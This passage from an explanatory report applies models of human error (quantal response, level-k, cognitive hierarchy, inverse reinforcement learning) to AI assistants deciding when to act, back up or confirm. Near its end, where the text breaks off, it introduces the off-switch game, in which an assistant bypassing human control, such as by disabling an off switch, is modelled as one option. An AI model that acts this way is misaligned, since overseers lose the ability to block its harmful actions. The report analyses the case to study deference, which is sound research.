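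chance that the next instruction is wrong ≈ 0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.01 ≈ 14.1%

This is above the threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, so the best plan changes.

| Assistant's plan | New user (2.9% errors) | After one error (14.1% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 9.13 | 5.77 |
| Act with a partial backup | 9.30 | 6.62 |
| Confirm first | 7.94 | 7.72 |

An assistant that treated slips as independent would keep expecting a 2.9% chance of a slip and making backups, however many mistakes it saw. One that used only a ninth of the information, as the observers did, would raise its estimate to about 3.5% and still make backups. Either assistant would earn 1.1 less per instruction, on average, than one that switched to confirming.

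The switch need not be permanent. After one error, six correct instructions in a row bring the estimate back below the threshold, and after two errors in a row, it takes 20. These numbers depend on the invented mix of users, but the error rates in the box experiment would lead to the same switch, since 2.4% is well below the threshold and 12.7% is above it.

Confirming also becomes less reliable if the person who gave the wrong instruction is likely to make another mistake when checking it. Suppose such people approve the wrong deletion one time in five, with a payoff of −22 (the usual −20, minus 2 for the wasted time). After one error, confirming is then worth about 6.9 instead of 7.7. It is still better than making the backup, but only slightly.

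The assistant can update its estimate only if it finds out about the error. If the person answers no when asked to confirm, the assistant finds out immediately, but if it has made a backup and deleted the folder, nobody may notice for weeks. As in the quantal cognitive hierarchy, the assistant also learns less from an error if it confirms everything. A wrong instruction is a stronger sign of further mistakes when the person knows the assistant will act at once, just as the costlier wrong boxes were.

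An error could also make someone more careful. A person who has just lost a folder, for example, may read the next name twice. The box experiment did not test this, because participants who chose a wrong box were not told. If the extra care brings a person's error rate back below 9%, the assistant should keep making backups. An assistant could find out whether this happens by recording what its users do after they discover a mistake.

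### Advice for players who do not follow it

One defence of the refinements is that they advise people how to play rather than predict how they will. Gonçalves and colleagues draw this distinction, and note that most discussion of off-path behaviour has been about how people should reason. On this view, experiments in which people ignore the advice do not show that it is bad.

But a player may do badly by following the advice when the others don't. In the original-order version of Sadanand and Tsakas's experiment, Player 1 handed the move to Player 3 46% of the time, and Player 2 passed it on 74% of the time. Against opponents who behave like this, a Player 3 who goes right earns about 1.06 on average, in the units of the first table. Always going left, as in the perfect equilibrium, would earn only 0.54. Player 2 would also do worse by following the advice and stopping, which earns 1. Passing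 earns about 2.6, because Player 3 went right 64% of the time.

The advice to react sensibly in every situation is still sound if "sensibly" means taking into account what the other players are likely to do. By that standard, the people who passed as Player 2 were right. An assistant can follow this advice by planning a response to every possible mistake and estimating from data how often each one happens.

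Assumptions about which mistakes are more likely need more caution. Under proper equilibrium, the assistant in the earlier example protects the personal files, on the assumption that naming the system folder is vanishingly rare. The box experiment gives reason to doubt this: serious mistakes were less common, but people who made them were especially likely to make another. If a user names the system folder, the assistant should start protecting the system files, because that user is much more likely than others to do it again.

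## Which model best predicts what people choose?

Economists have compared quantal response, level-k and combinations of the two on tens of thousands of choices in laboratory games. Such models are useful partly because people often change what they do even when the equilibrium stays the same.

### When behaviour moves and the equilibrium does not

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and whoever claimed more pays the other R cents. If R is above 1, the best reply to any claim above 180 is to claim one cent less, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

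*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports how 50 economics students played once with the penalty, R, at 180 and once with it at 5. When R was 180, nearly 80% claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. When R was 5, about the same share claimed 300, and the average was 280. Practice did not bring people closer to the equilibrium when the penalty was small. In a repeated version with claims from 80 to 200 and a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. With a penalty of 80, the average claim was 81 in the last three rounds.

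Quantal response can explain this, because a larger penalty raises the cost of claiming too much. If the other player claims 250, claiming 300 instead of 249 loses 9 cents when R is 5 and 359 cents when R is 180. Level-k reasoning gives a similar prediction without any noise. A level-1 player, who expects the other player to claim at random, does best by claiming 290 or 291 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180. When R is 5, each further level lowers the claim by only about a cent.

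The same pattern appears in Nagel's guessing game, where many first guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number. The equilibrium guess is 0 whether the target is half or two thirds of the average, but the level-1 guess is 25 for half and 33 for two thirds.

Another of Goeree and Holt's games is closer to assistance, since both players want the same outcome. Each chooses an effort from 110 to 170 and receives the lower of the two efforts, minus c times their own. For any c between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same effort, whatever its level, and both do best when they choose 170. Most people chose efforts at or near 170 when c was 0.1, but at or near 110 when c was 0.9. With c at 0.9, two players who both choose 170 get 17 each, compared with 11 each if both choose 110, but someone who chooses 170 while the other chooses 110 loses 43. A person can therefore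 want the best joint outcome and still avoid a plan that depends on their partner's effort.

In a third game, the first player can take a safe payoff or let the second player choose between an outcome that is good for both and one that is worse for both. When the worse outcome cost the second player a substantial amount, most first players let the second player choose, and no second player chose the worse outcome. When it cost the second player only 2 cents, most first players took the safe payoff. First players seem to have expected more mistakes when a mistake would cost the second player little. An assistant deciding whether to rely on a person faces a similar choice, except that when the two share a payoff, the person's mistake hurts both equally.

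Goeree and Holt designed their games in pairs to bring out such contrasts. Their results show that equilibrium predictions can fail badly, but not how often they fail in games not chosen for this purpose.

### Scoring predictions on new games

Quantal response and level-k can both explain people's choices in the traveller's dilemma after the fact, so choosing between them requires a score. Wright and Leyton-Brown used likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities a model assigned to the choices people made. Suppose 5 of 100 people name the wrong folder. A model that predicts a 5% error rate and one that predicts 45% both consider the right folder more likely, so counting correct guesses gives them the same score. But the first model's likelihood is about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as high. The difference matters because the assistant should make a backup if the error rate is 5%, but confirm the folder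 with the user if it is 45%.

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit old data closely and still predict new data badly. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore divided the games into ten parts, fitted each model to nine of them and scored it on the tenth, using each part as the test in turn. They repeated this with ten different divisions. All the choices from one game went into the same part, so every test used new games, though some of the same people appeared in both the fitting and test data.

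A model's ranking on the data used to fit it matched its ranking on the test data only 45% of the time. One version of level-k with noise, for example, ranked fifth on the fitting data but 14th on the new games.

### Ten experiments in one comparison

The combined data covered 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten studies. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an option that someone chose, so the likelihood of the data under the model would have been zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown fixed this by assuming that players choose at random some of the time. The model fit the data best when random choice made up well over half of its prediction.

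Even then, it predicted the combined data worse than all the behavioural models. Of those, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy predicted the combined data better than quantal response equilibrium, but the order varied between individual studies. Models that combine noisy choice with a limited number of reasoning steps generally did best. The table compares four models on the combined data. Each test part held about 1,390 choices, and the last column uses that number to convert each score into the average factor by which the model raised the probability of the option a person chose.

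| Model | Parameters | Likelihood relative to random choice | Factor per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | about 10⁹⁰ | 1.16 |
| Quantal level-k, original version | 5 | 10¹⁰⁹ | 1.20 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 10¹¹⁰ | 1.20 |
| Quantal level-k, best variant | 7 | 10¹¹³ | 1.21 |

The enormous ratios come from multiplying small advantages over many choices. Most of the games had three options, so random choice gives each one a probability of 33%. The best models typically gave about 40% to the option a person took. People often choose differently in the same game, so no model of the whole population could get close to 100%.

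Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the quantal cognitive hierarchy model with two parameters, because it predicts almost as well as the best variant and its scores vary less. They suggest starting with a precision of 0.20, with payoffs measured in cents, and an average of 1.12 reasoning steps, which puts 33% of people at level 0. In the folder example, if those people pick between the two folders at random, at least 16% of instructions are wrong, so confirming first is the best plan at any precision.

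The ranking did not hold in 23 of the games, where quantal response equilibrium predicted choices better than any other model. In these games, two rounds of removing options that are always worse than another leave each player with only one option. Giving an assistant an instruction resembles these games, because the right instruction is better for the person whatever the assistant does. The advantage of modelling several levels may therefore be smaller when the person has an obvious best choice.

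### Who is at level 0, and what do they do?

The recommendation for the folders depends heavily on the estimated share of people at level 0. For the original quantal level-k model, Wright and Leyton-Brown put it at 32% (range 29% to 35%). Earlier estimates ran from 0% to 42%, and many studies assume that almost nobody is at level 0. The estimated share is higher in the plain cognitive hierarchy because that model has no other source of mistakes. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate its average number of steps at 0.51 to 0.76, which corresponds to level-0 shares between 47% and 60%.

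These shares do not show how many people choose at random, since a level-0 player may follow a simple rule instead. In one of Goeree and Holt's games, for example, two thirds of the people in one role chose an option that appears in no equilibrium but guaranteed them 30 cents. The other options could earn them at most 20 cents more and could lose them a dollar or more. Adding $3 to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, hardly changed the result.

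In their study of level-0 behaviour, Wright and Leyton-Brown replaced random choice with a weighted mixture of such rules. A level-0 player in the new model favours options that:

- could lead to the highest payoff
- have the best worst case
- could give both players the most equal payoffs
- would be best if the other player made the same choice.

Some random choice also remained. The change greatly improved the predictions of level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and the quantal cognitive hierarchy, and it brought the first two much closer to the third. Adding a fifth or sixth rule improved the fit to old data but worsened predictions for new games.

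Fairness had by far the largest weight of the four rules, but it can't help predict what someone will do in an assistance game, because both players always receive the same payoff. The first two rules still apply to the folders, and both favour the right instruction. But level-0 people would make many mistakes, since nearly half the weight went to random choice. If a third of people are at level 0 and nobody else makes mistakes, confirming is the best plan when the level-0 group names the wrong folder more than about 28% of the time.

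The richer description also changed how many people counted as level 0. The estimate was 37% whether the model assumed that level-0 players chose at random or followed the four rules. When Wright and Leyton-Brown let level-0 players also respond to the size of the payoffs, the estimate rose to 65%, and random choice almost disappeared. A designer therefore can't use a level-0 share estimated with one model in another that defines level-0 behavior differently.

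### A test with thousands of games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 times as many games. It used 2,416 computer-generated games, each with two players and two options per player, and 4,673 people in the United States made 93,460 choices. Each person played up to 20 games, with a new partner each time and no feedback until the end.

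The researchers trained a neural network to predict how many people would choose each option, without building in any theory of how people reason. They then measured each theory's completeness, which is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory achieved. The study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) also gives the average squared errors, which the table shows as a typical error in the predicted share of people who choose an option.

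| Model | Typical error (percentage points) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.6 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40.3 | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 16.4 | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 14.8 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise | 13.5 | 86% |
| Level 2 with the same additions | 13.5 | 86% |
| Level 2, noise and beliefs vary with the game | 10.4 | 96% |
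| Levels, noise and beliefs all vary with the game | 9.8 | 97% |
| Neural network | 8.5 | 100% |

Nash equilibrium has a larger typical error than guessing because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same option. Its completeness score, which the journal version lowers to 22%, measures only how well its predictions track differences between games.

Quantal response equilibrium and a model with a fixed number of levels of reasoning predicted choices almost equally well once both allowed for risk aversion and for people's beliefs about how noisy others are. Letting the noise vary from game to game improved predictions much more than choosing between the two models. Part of the network's remaining error is unavoidable, because with only about 39 choices per game, chance alone would produce a typical error of about 6.5 points.

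Zhu and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,008 participants and 500 games, to test whether the models would work with new people as well as new games. The level-2 model with fixed noise had a typical error of 12.6 points, compared with 9.0 for the version in which everything varied with the game.

Prediction errors of this size could easily lead an assistant to choose the wrong plan. In the folder example, if the model predicts a mistake rate of 5% when the true rate is 15%, the assistant would make a backup when it should confirm first. The typical prediction error may be smaller when nearly everyone makes the same choice, but a designer would need to check that separately.

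### What makes a game harder

Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of a game that were associated with noisier choices. Choices were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players the highest payoff they could get. They were noisier when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when payoffs varied more, and when each option was much better than the other in some cases and much worse in others. For example, comparing an option that pays 30 or 10 with one that pays 10 or 30 is harder than comparing one that always pays 30 with one that always pays 10, although the options differ by 20 in every case.

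The features explained about a third of the variation in noise. People also took longer and felt less certain of their choices in games that scored as more complex, but the correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.24.

These results suggest that people may be more precise in assistance games than in the average game in the study. When the players share a payoff, the best outcome for one is also the best for the other, and that outcome is always an equilibrium. Naming the right folder is also better under every plan, so the person doesn't have to weigh one case against another. The block-building task is harder, because someone who wants the short shape has to work out what the robot will infer from a move. A designer who estimated a single precision from simple instructions and used it for moves like these would probably expect too few mistakes.

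Under this model, people also seem to expect others to be much noisier than they are themselves. In the level-2 version with variable noise, the average precision was 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from others. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a gap in the same direction, with level-2 players acting as if level-1 players had a precision of 0.05 when the estimate was 0.16. They note that level-2 players may instead expect some of the others to be at level 0. Either way, people have another reason to avoid signals that an assistant would have to interpret.

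### Is a person's level stable?

If an assistant estimates how far a person thinks ahead in one task and uses that estimate in another, it assumes that the person's level stays the same. A model can predict choices in new games well without this being true. For example, if a third of people are at level 0 in every game, the predictions can still be accurate even if different people make up that third each time.

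The evidence is mixed on whether individuals keep the same level from game to game. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite four studies, by Stahl and Wilson and by others, in which people showed "surprising stability" in their apparent levels. But Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber found no correlation between people's estimated levels in two different families of games. Levels that change between games could also explain the results of Hargreaves Heap and colleagues.

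Even the share of people at each level of reasoning seems to change with the game. In the four games of the combined data that had more than five options per player, the cognitive hierarchy model's median estimate was an average of only 0.22 steps of reasoning, which would put 80% of people at level 0. Four games are too few to be conclusive, but the result may matter for an assistant, whose tasks often offer far more than five options.

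A person may not reason at a single level even within one game. *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (Xu, Cheng and Chen, 2023) studied people who played the same game for 49 rounds. Each player picks a positive whole number, and the lowest number that only one person picked wins. The paper's method starts by guessing the share of people at each level and calculates what each level would do. It then finds the mixture of levels that best matches each person's choices, averages these mixtures to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle.

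Xu and colleagues report that the method came almost 50% closer to the observed choices than a quantal cognitive hierarchy with the usual Poisson shares. Because this measures fit to existing data, it is only weak evidence of how well the method would predict choices in a new game. The method does offer a way to track how a person's play changes with experience, which an assistant would need if a user learned to think further ahead.

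Zhu and colleagues modelled differences between games and did not try to explain differences between people, though their data could help to do so, since most participants played 20 games. Until someone finds a measure of a person's level that carries over reliably from one task to another, an assistant has better reason to estimate a person's error rate separately for each kind of task. For example, someone who always names the right folder may still be careless about who can open a shared file.

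### Strangers who play once

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who play a single game with a stranger. Zhu and colleagues drew the players' payoffs at random, so games in which both players always receive the same amount would be rare. The ten older studies also included many games in which the players' interests conflict. In such games, a model has to predict how people deal with someone who may gain from their loss. An assistant's user doesn't have to consider whether the assistant would gain from their loss.

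Repetition could also change the ranking of the models. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that equilibrium may predict better when people have time to adjust to each other, although they also cite evidence against this. In 1950, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation had the same pair of people play a game 100 times, and John Nash objected that the pair were really playing "one large multi-move game". A person who works with an assistant every day is also playing one long game. They can learn how it handles vague instructions, and they may accept a bad result now to teach it something it can use later.

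The participants also saw every payoff in a table and rarely had much at stake. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, they could gain at most 50 cents from their choices. The researchers warn that outcomes and other people's intentions are often unclear outside the laboratory. An assistant's user may not know what a folder contains or what the assistant will do with it.

The methods in these studies are easier to apply to AI assistance than their numerical results. A designer with records from many users, rather than the five in the Minecraft study, could fit each model to some tasks and score it on others, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did with games. The designer should also leave some users out of the fitting entirely, because the assistant will have to work with new users.

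## What a wrong model of the person costs

Even the best models in these comparisons predicted people's choices imperfectly, so an assistant always has to plan with a model that is partly wrong. The harm depends on the kind of error and on what the assistant uses the model for. A model that predicts people's instructions well may still lead the assistant to the wrong conclusion about what they want.

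### Reading too much or too little into an action

In the block-building game, the assistant R1 models the person as literal (H0), building as if alone. R3 models the person as pedagogic (H2), choosing moves that show what the goal is. R1 can therefore miss a deliberate signal, and R3 can read a signal into an action that wasn't meant as one.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that a pair in which R3 sees signals that aren't there never does better than a pair in which R1 misses real ones. If J is again the joint value of two plans, their full ranking is

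J(H2, R3) ≥ J(H2, R1) ≥ J(H0, R1) ≥ J(H0, R3)

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

1. R3 is the best response to H2, so R1 cannot do better with H2 than R3 does.
2. H2 adapts to R1, so H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does.
3. R1 is the best response to H0, so R3 cannot do better with H0 than R1 does.

The proof assumes that the players share a payoff and that each assistant responds perfectly to its model of the person. It requires much less of the person, who can be a poor teacher as long as trying to teach R1 doesn't lower the payoff.

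The theorem ranks the pairs by payoff, but it doesn't show which mistake lowers the payoff more. In the block game, suppose 20% of people want the short shape. R1 then always completes the tall shape. The 80% who want it get 2 and the rest get 0, so the average is 1.6 whether or not people signal. R3 averages 2 with people who signal. With literal people, it builds the right shape for everyone who wants the short one. But those who want the tall one put their block beside the stack half the time, and R3 then builds the short shape, so they get 1 on average. The average across all literal people is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

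| Person | Literal assistant (R1) | Pedagogic assistant (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic (H2) | 1.6 | 2 |
| Literal (H0) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Either mistake lowers the value by 0.4 here. If a share p of users signal, R3 is worth 1.2 + 0.8p, so reading actions as deliberate signals is the better plan only if more than half of users signal. An assistant that knew p could do no better than choose between these two plans, because its only real decision is what to do after a block goes beside the stack.

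The break-even share of users who signal depends on b, the probability of the short shape. When b is below one third, R3 is the better choice if more than (1 − 3b)/(1 − b) of users signal. At b = 0.1, that is 78%. When b is above one third, R1 and R3 respond the same way, so the choice between them doesn't matter.

### Whether more control is an answer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that R3 gives people more control over the outcome "regardless of modeling accuracy". But this doesn't refute the theorem, which is about the average payoff. With literal people, R3 still averages 1.2 against R1's 1.6, because it helps the minority who want the short shape but does worse for some of the majority.

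The reply is more convincing if people learn from experience. Someone who wants the tall shape and keeps getting the short one may discover that R3 understands a block on top of the stack as a signal. R1 earns 1.6 however much its users learn. R3 earns more than that overall if literal users start to signal before they are halfway through their time with it. Neither paper measured how quickly people discover such signals. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler assistants may be easier for people to teach, but nobody can teach R1 to build the short shape in this example.

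### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus doing*. Sixty people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per tile. The assistant had to work out from a person's route which of the eight combinations was correct.

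One group earned points only for their own route. The experimenters told the other group that another person would learn from their route and that they would also earn the points that person scored. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

As the theorem predicts, the literal assistant was more accurate with the teaching group than the pedagogic assistant was with the other group. But the pedagogic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal one with the teaching group, where it should have done better, though that difference could be chance. The pedagogic assistant was more accurate than the literal one with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as its model assumed.

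Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had acted literally. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of that group. When 30% of the simulated teachers acted literally, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pedagogic assistant would still have been ahead after that drop, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. The problem arose even though earlier work had matched the model's settings to human demonstrations.

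*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) reports a result that seems to contradict the ranking, but the theorem doesn't apply because neither learner in the experiment is a best response to the teacher. Simulated robots learned to arrange blocks by watching an artificial teacher. Their score was the share of goals they identified multiplied by the share they could reach. With 100 demonstrations per goal from a teacher that made no effort to be clear, a "pragmatic" learner scored 0.52 and a literal one 0.15. The pragmatic learner has no model of the teacher, but during training it gets a bonus when it can recognise its own goal from its own actions.

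An assistant that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on either interpretation. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), language models built block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. One speaker left out a detail only when the context made it clear. The other also left out details when the context suggested the wrong answer, as it did in 8 of 12 incomplete instructions. The model gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

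Asking earns 5 points with either speaker. Following the context earns 10 with the careful speaker but loses 3.3 on average with the careless one. Mistaking the careless speaker for the careful one therefore lowers the score by 8.3 points per incomplete instruction, and the opposite mistake lowers it by 5. None of the three 2025 models adapted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked about nine.

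### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic assistant by giving it a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models. The mixture predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either model alone, but the assistant did not infer their goals any more accurately.

They used a small numerical example to prove that a model can predict actions better and still infer goals worse. In terms of folders, suppose nine people give these instructions:

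| Instruction | People who want A deleted | People who want B deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete A" | 2 | 0 |
| "Delete the old one" | 1 | 2 |
| "Delete B" | 0 | 4 |

In the first model, people name the folder two thirds of the time and otherwise call it "the old one". These rates match the data exactly. In the second, people who want A deleted do the same, but those who want B deleted say "the old one" two thirds of the time. The nine instructions are four times as likely under the first model.

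The assistant starts by treating the two goals as equally likely. When it hears "delete the old one", the first model leaves the odds even, while the second gives a two-thirds probability that the person wants B deleted. The second model does better because two of the three people who said this wanted B deleted. It gives the nine true goals a combined probability of 14.8%, compared with 12.5% for the first.

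In this example, the second model does better only because its error offsets another error. Six of the nine people wanted B deleted, so the assistant was wrong to start with even odds. With the right starting odds, the first model would also give B a probability of two thirds.

A model that predicts people's instructions better can still infer their goals worse, even when the starting odds are right, because its advantage may come from predicting things unrelated to the goal. Suppose people name the right folder 95% of the time and say "please" 90% of the time. One model has the "please" rate right but puts the folder rate at 70%. Another has the folder rate right but puts the "please" rate at 50%. The first predicts whole instructions better, giving them a typical probability of 48%, compared with 41% for the second. But it would lead the assistant to confirm every instruction, which is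 worth 7.9, instead of making a backup, which is worth 8.8.

Similarly, in the Minecraft study, the model that best predicted people's actions did not produce the best assistant. A designer can check for this by testing how well each model recovers people's goals in tasks where the goals are known. The designer could also fit a model directly to recover goals, but Milli and Dragan note that the calculation is harder.

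### When the person is still learning

A person may also be finding out what they want, for example by trying several ways of organising their files. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of either 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that the person didn't know at the start. In each round, the person requested an option, the assistant decided which one to take, and the person saw the reward. The assistant saw only the requests.

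The researchers trained one assistant for each of five ways of learning, and another for a person who already knows the best option but sometimes errs. They tested every assistant with every kind of person. The table shows how much the assistant's help changed the total payoff. The third column gives the range for the four assistants trained for a way of learning other than the person's.

| How the person chooses | Right model | Wrong way of learning | Assumes the person already knows |
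|---|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −2.20 to −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −2.21 to +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −1.53 to +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising and little-tried options, with noise | +2.43 | −1.19 to +2.51 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal calculation | −0.71 | −1.09 to −0.28 | −1.50 |

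An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option did more harm than good in four of the five cases. Assuming the wrong way of learning lowered the payoff in 11 of 20 cases. The nearly optimal learner did worse even when the assistant had the right model of it, because there was little left to improve and training produced only an approximation of the best assistant.

One harm is that the assistant can make the effect of a person's early bad luck permanent. Suppose someone tries a new option once, gets nothing and goes back to a familiar one. An assistant that assumes they know what is best will take their repeated requests as evidence that the familiar option is better, and keep choosing it. Neither of them tries the new option again, even if it is better. Chan and colleagues proved that this can keep the pair's average payoff below the best possible, however long they continue.

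Some people who do badly alone are easy to help. The second learner in the table always shows by their next request whether the last option gave a reward, so an assistant that knows this can work out every reward. With its help, the learner's total reward was 3.5 below what always choosing the best option would have given, compared with 3.2 below for the best learner without help. The shortfall doubled when the assistant assumed the learner already knew the best option. The experiment simulated all of these people, so it doesn't show how often real people learn in ways an assistant would misread.

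*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall per round shrinks to zero, it can learn which option is best, for example by copying the person's last choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is than the others. Such a guarantee becomes possible if the person's choices gradually settle into the logit rule and the observer knows the rule's parameter λ and the sum of the payoffs.

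To decide whether to confirm an instruction, an assistant needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. If it knows only that deleting the right folder is better than deleting the wrong one, it can't tell whether a mistake would make the outcome worse by 30 units or by 2.

### From a small error to the wrong goal

An error in the precision λ alone does limited damage to the inferred goal, because the order of the options stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such an error only rescales the inferred payoffs, since the logit rule depends on the product of λ and the payoffs.

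The scale still matters if the assistant compares these payoffs with something it measures separately, such as the person's time. Suppose people can't see the assistant's plan, expect it to act immediately, and name the wrong folder 10% of the time. Since a mistake would mean a loss of 30 for them, their λ is about 0.073. An assistant that assumes a λ three times as high will infer a loss of only 10. It will then value acting immediately at 9 and confirming at 7.8, although acting immediately is really worth 7.

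Underestimating a person's precision may be safer than overestimating it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested different assumptions with simulated people who ranged from random to optimal, and found that slightly underestimating their precision was better than overestimating it. The folder example has a similar asymmetry. If the assistant assumes a 5% error rate when the true rate is 20%, it makes a backup and earns 5.2 instead of 7.6. If it assumes 20% when the true rate is 5%, it confirms and earns 7.9 instead of 8.8.

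A designer can also vary λ from one judgement to another. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this when training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. A second language model checks each comparison for signs of cognitive bias, and the method gives less weight to comparisons that are probably biased. The trained model became more rational even when the data were strongly biased. But giving a biased judgement less weight does not show what the person would have preferred without the bias.

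It is worse to assume the wrong kind of mistake than to get λ wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues describe a person who looks only a few steps ahead and takes a small nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the person values the two rewards about equally. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the assistant's inferences far more than changing from one kind of irrationality to another did when the assistant knew the kind.

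More data of the same sort may not correct this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of how people decide still implies a definite set of payoffs, which may not be the person's own. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore proposes learning how people behave from tasks whose goals the researchers already know. In the folder example, a designer could tell people which folder to delete and record the instructions they give.

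Knowing what a person believes can help too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a person evaluates an AI's work without noticing a security flaw in its code. If the assistant knows what the person believed about the work, it can still learn what they value from their feedback.

Researchers disagree about how accurate a model needs to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out which departures from an assumed model keep the error in the inferred payoffs below a given limit. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe the goal by a set of numbers θ and prove that, under one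 condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The model's error is its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The condition is roughly that if an action loses its appeal as a reward rises, it doesn't regain that appeal as the reward rises further. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds.

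Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who overestimated their control or cared too much about immediate rewards, and found no case where a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred goal. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. As they moved the assistant's assumptions step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, it got better at estimating where people were trying to land. This test was favourable because every step led straight towards the right answer, whereas a designer who corrects one bias in a model may leave another in place.

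*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also criticizes how Hong and colleagues measure the error, since two goals can be close in θ but very different, or far apart in θ but similar. It also criticizes their assumption that only one goal fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

Hong and colleagues found that, without their condition, even a tiny error in the model of a person can lead the assistant to infer a goal far from the person's real one. For any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person for whom this happens. That person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, and differs from it only in the probabilities of the actions that the assistant happened to observe.

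This can happen with a rare instruction. Suppose the two folders are equally likely to be the right one. According to the assistant's model, 1 in 1,000 people who want A deleted say "clear out the archive", compared with 1 in 20,000 who want B deleted. The true figures are the other way round. The model is almost perfect overall, but when someone gives this instruction, the assistant puts the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of A when they are 20 to 1 in favour of B. It therefore makes a backup and deletes A instead of confirming, which lowers the payoff by about 19 on average.

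Because the instruction is so rare, the average loss over all instructions is only about 0.01. The assistant could avoid this loss by asking for confirmation whenever an instruction is unlikely under every goal in its model. In this example, it would ask once in every 1,900 instructions.

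## When to defer to a person who may be wrong

An assistant that asks for confirmation leaves the decision to the person, who may also get it wrong. Whether asking helps depends on how reliable the person's answer is compared with the assistant's judgement.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice of whether to defer. An assistant is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act without asking, stop (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person allow or block it. Because this is an assistance game, the person knows U and both players receive the same payoff. Acting without asking represents any way of bypassing human control, such as disabling an off switch.

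A faultless person allows the action whenever U is at least 0, so the three options are worth

acting: E[U]  stopping: 0  deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring is never worse than the other two options, because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Deferring is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, even if the assistant is nearly certain the action is good.

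Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, and the assistant puts the probability of the bad case at 0.3. Acting is worth 4 on average, and deferring to a faultless person is worth 7. If the person misjudges the action with probability e, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones:

value of deferring = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting as long as e is below 0.3. The table shows how this limit changes with the assistant's confidence.

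| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defer if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
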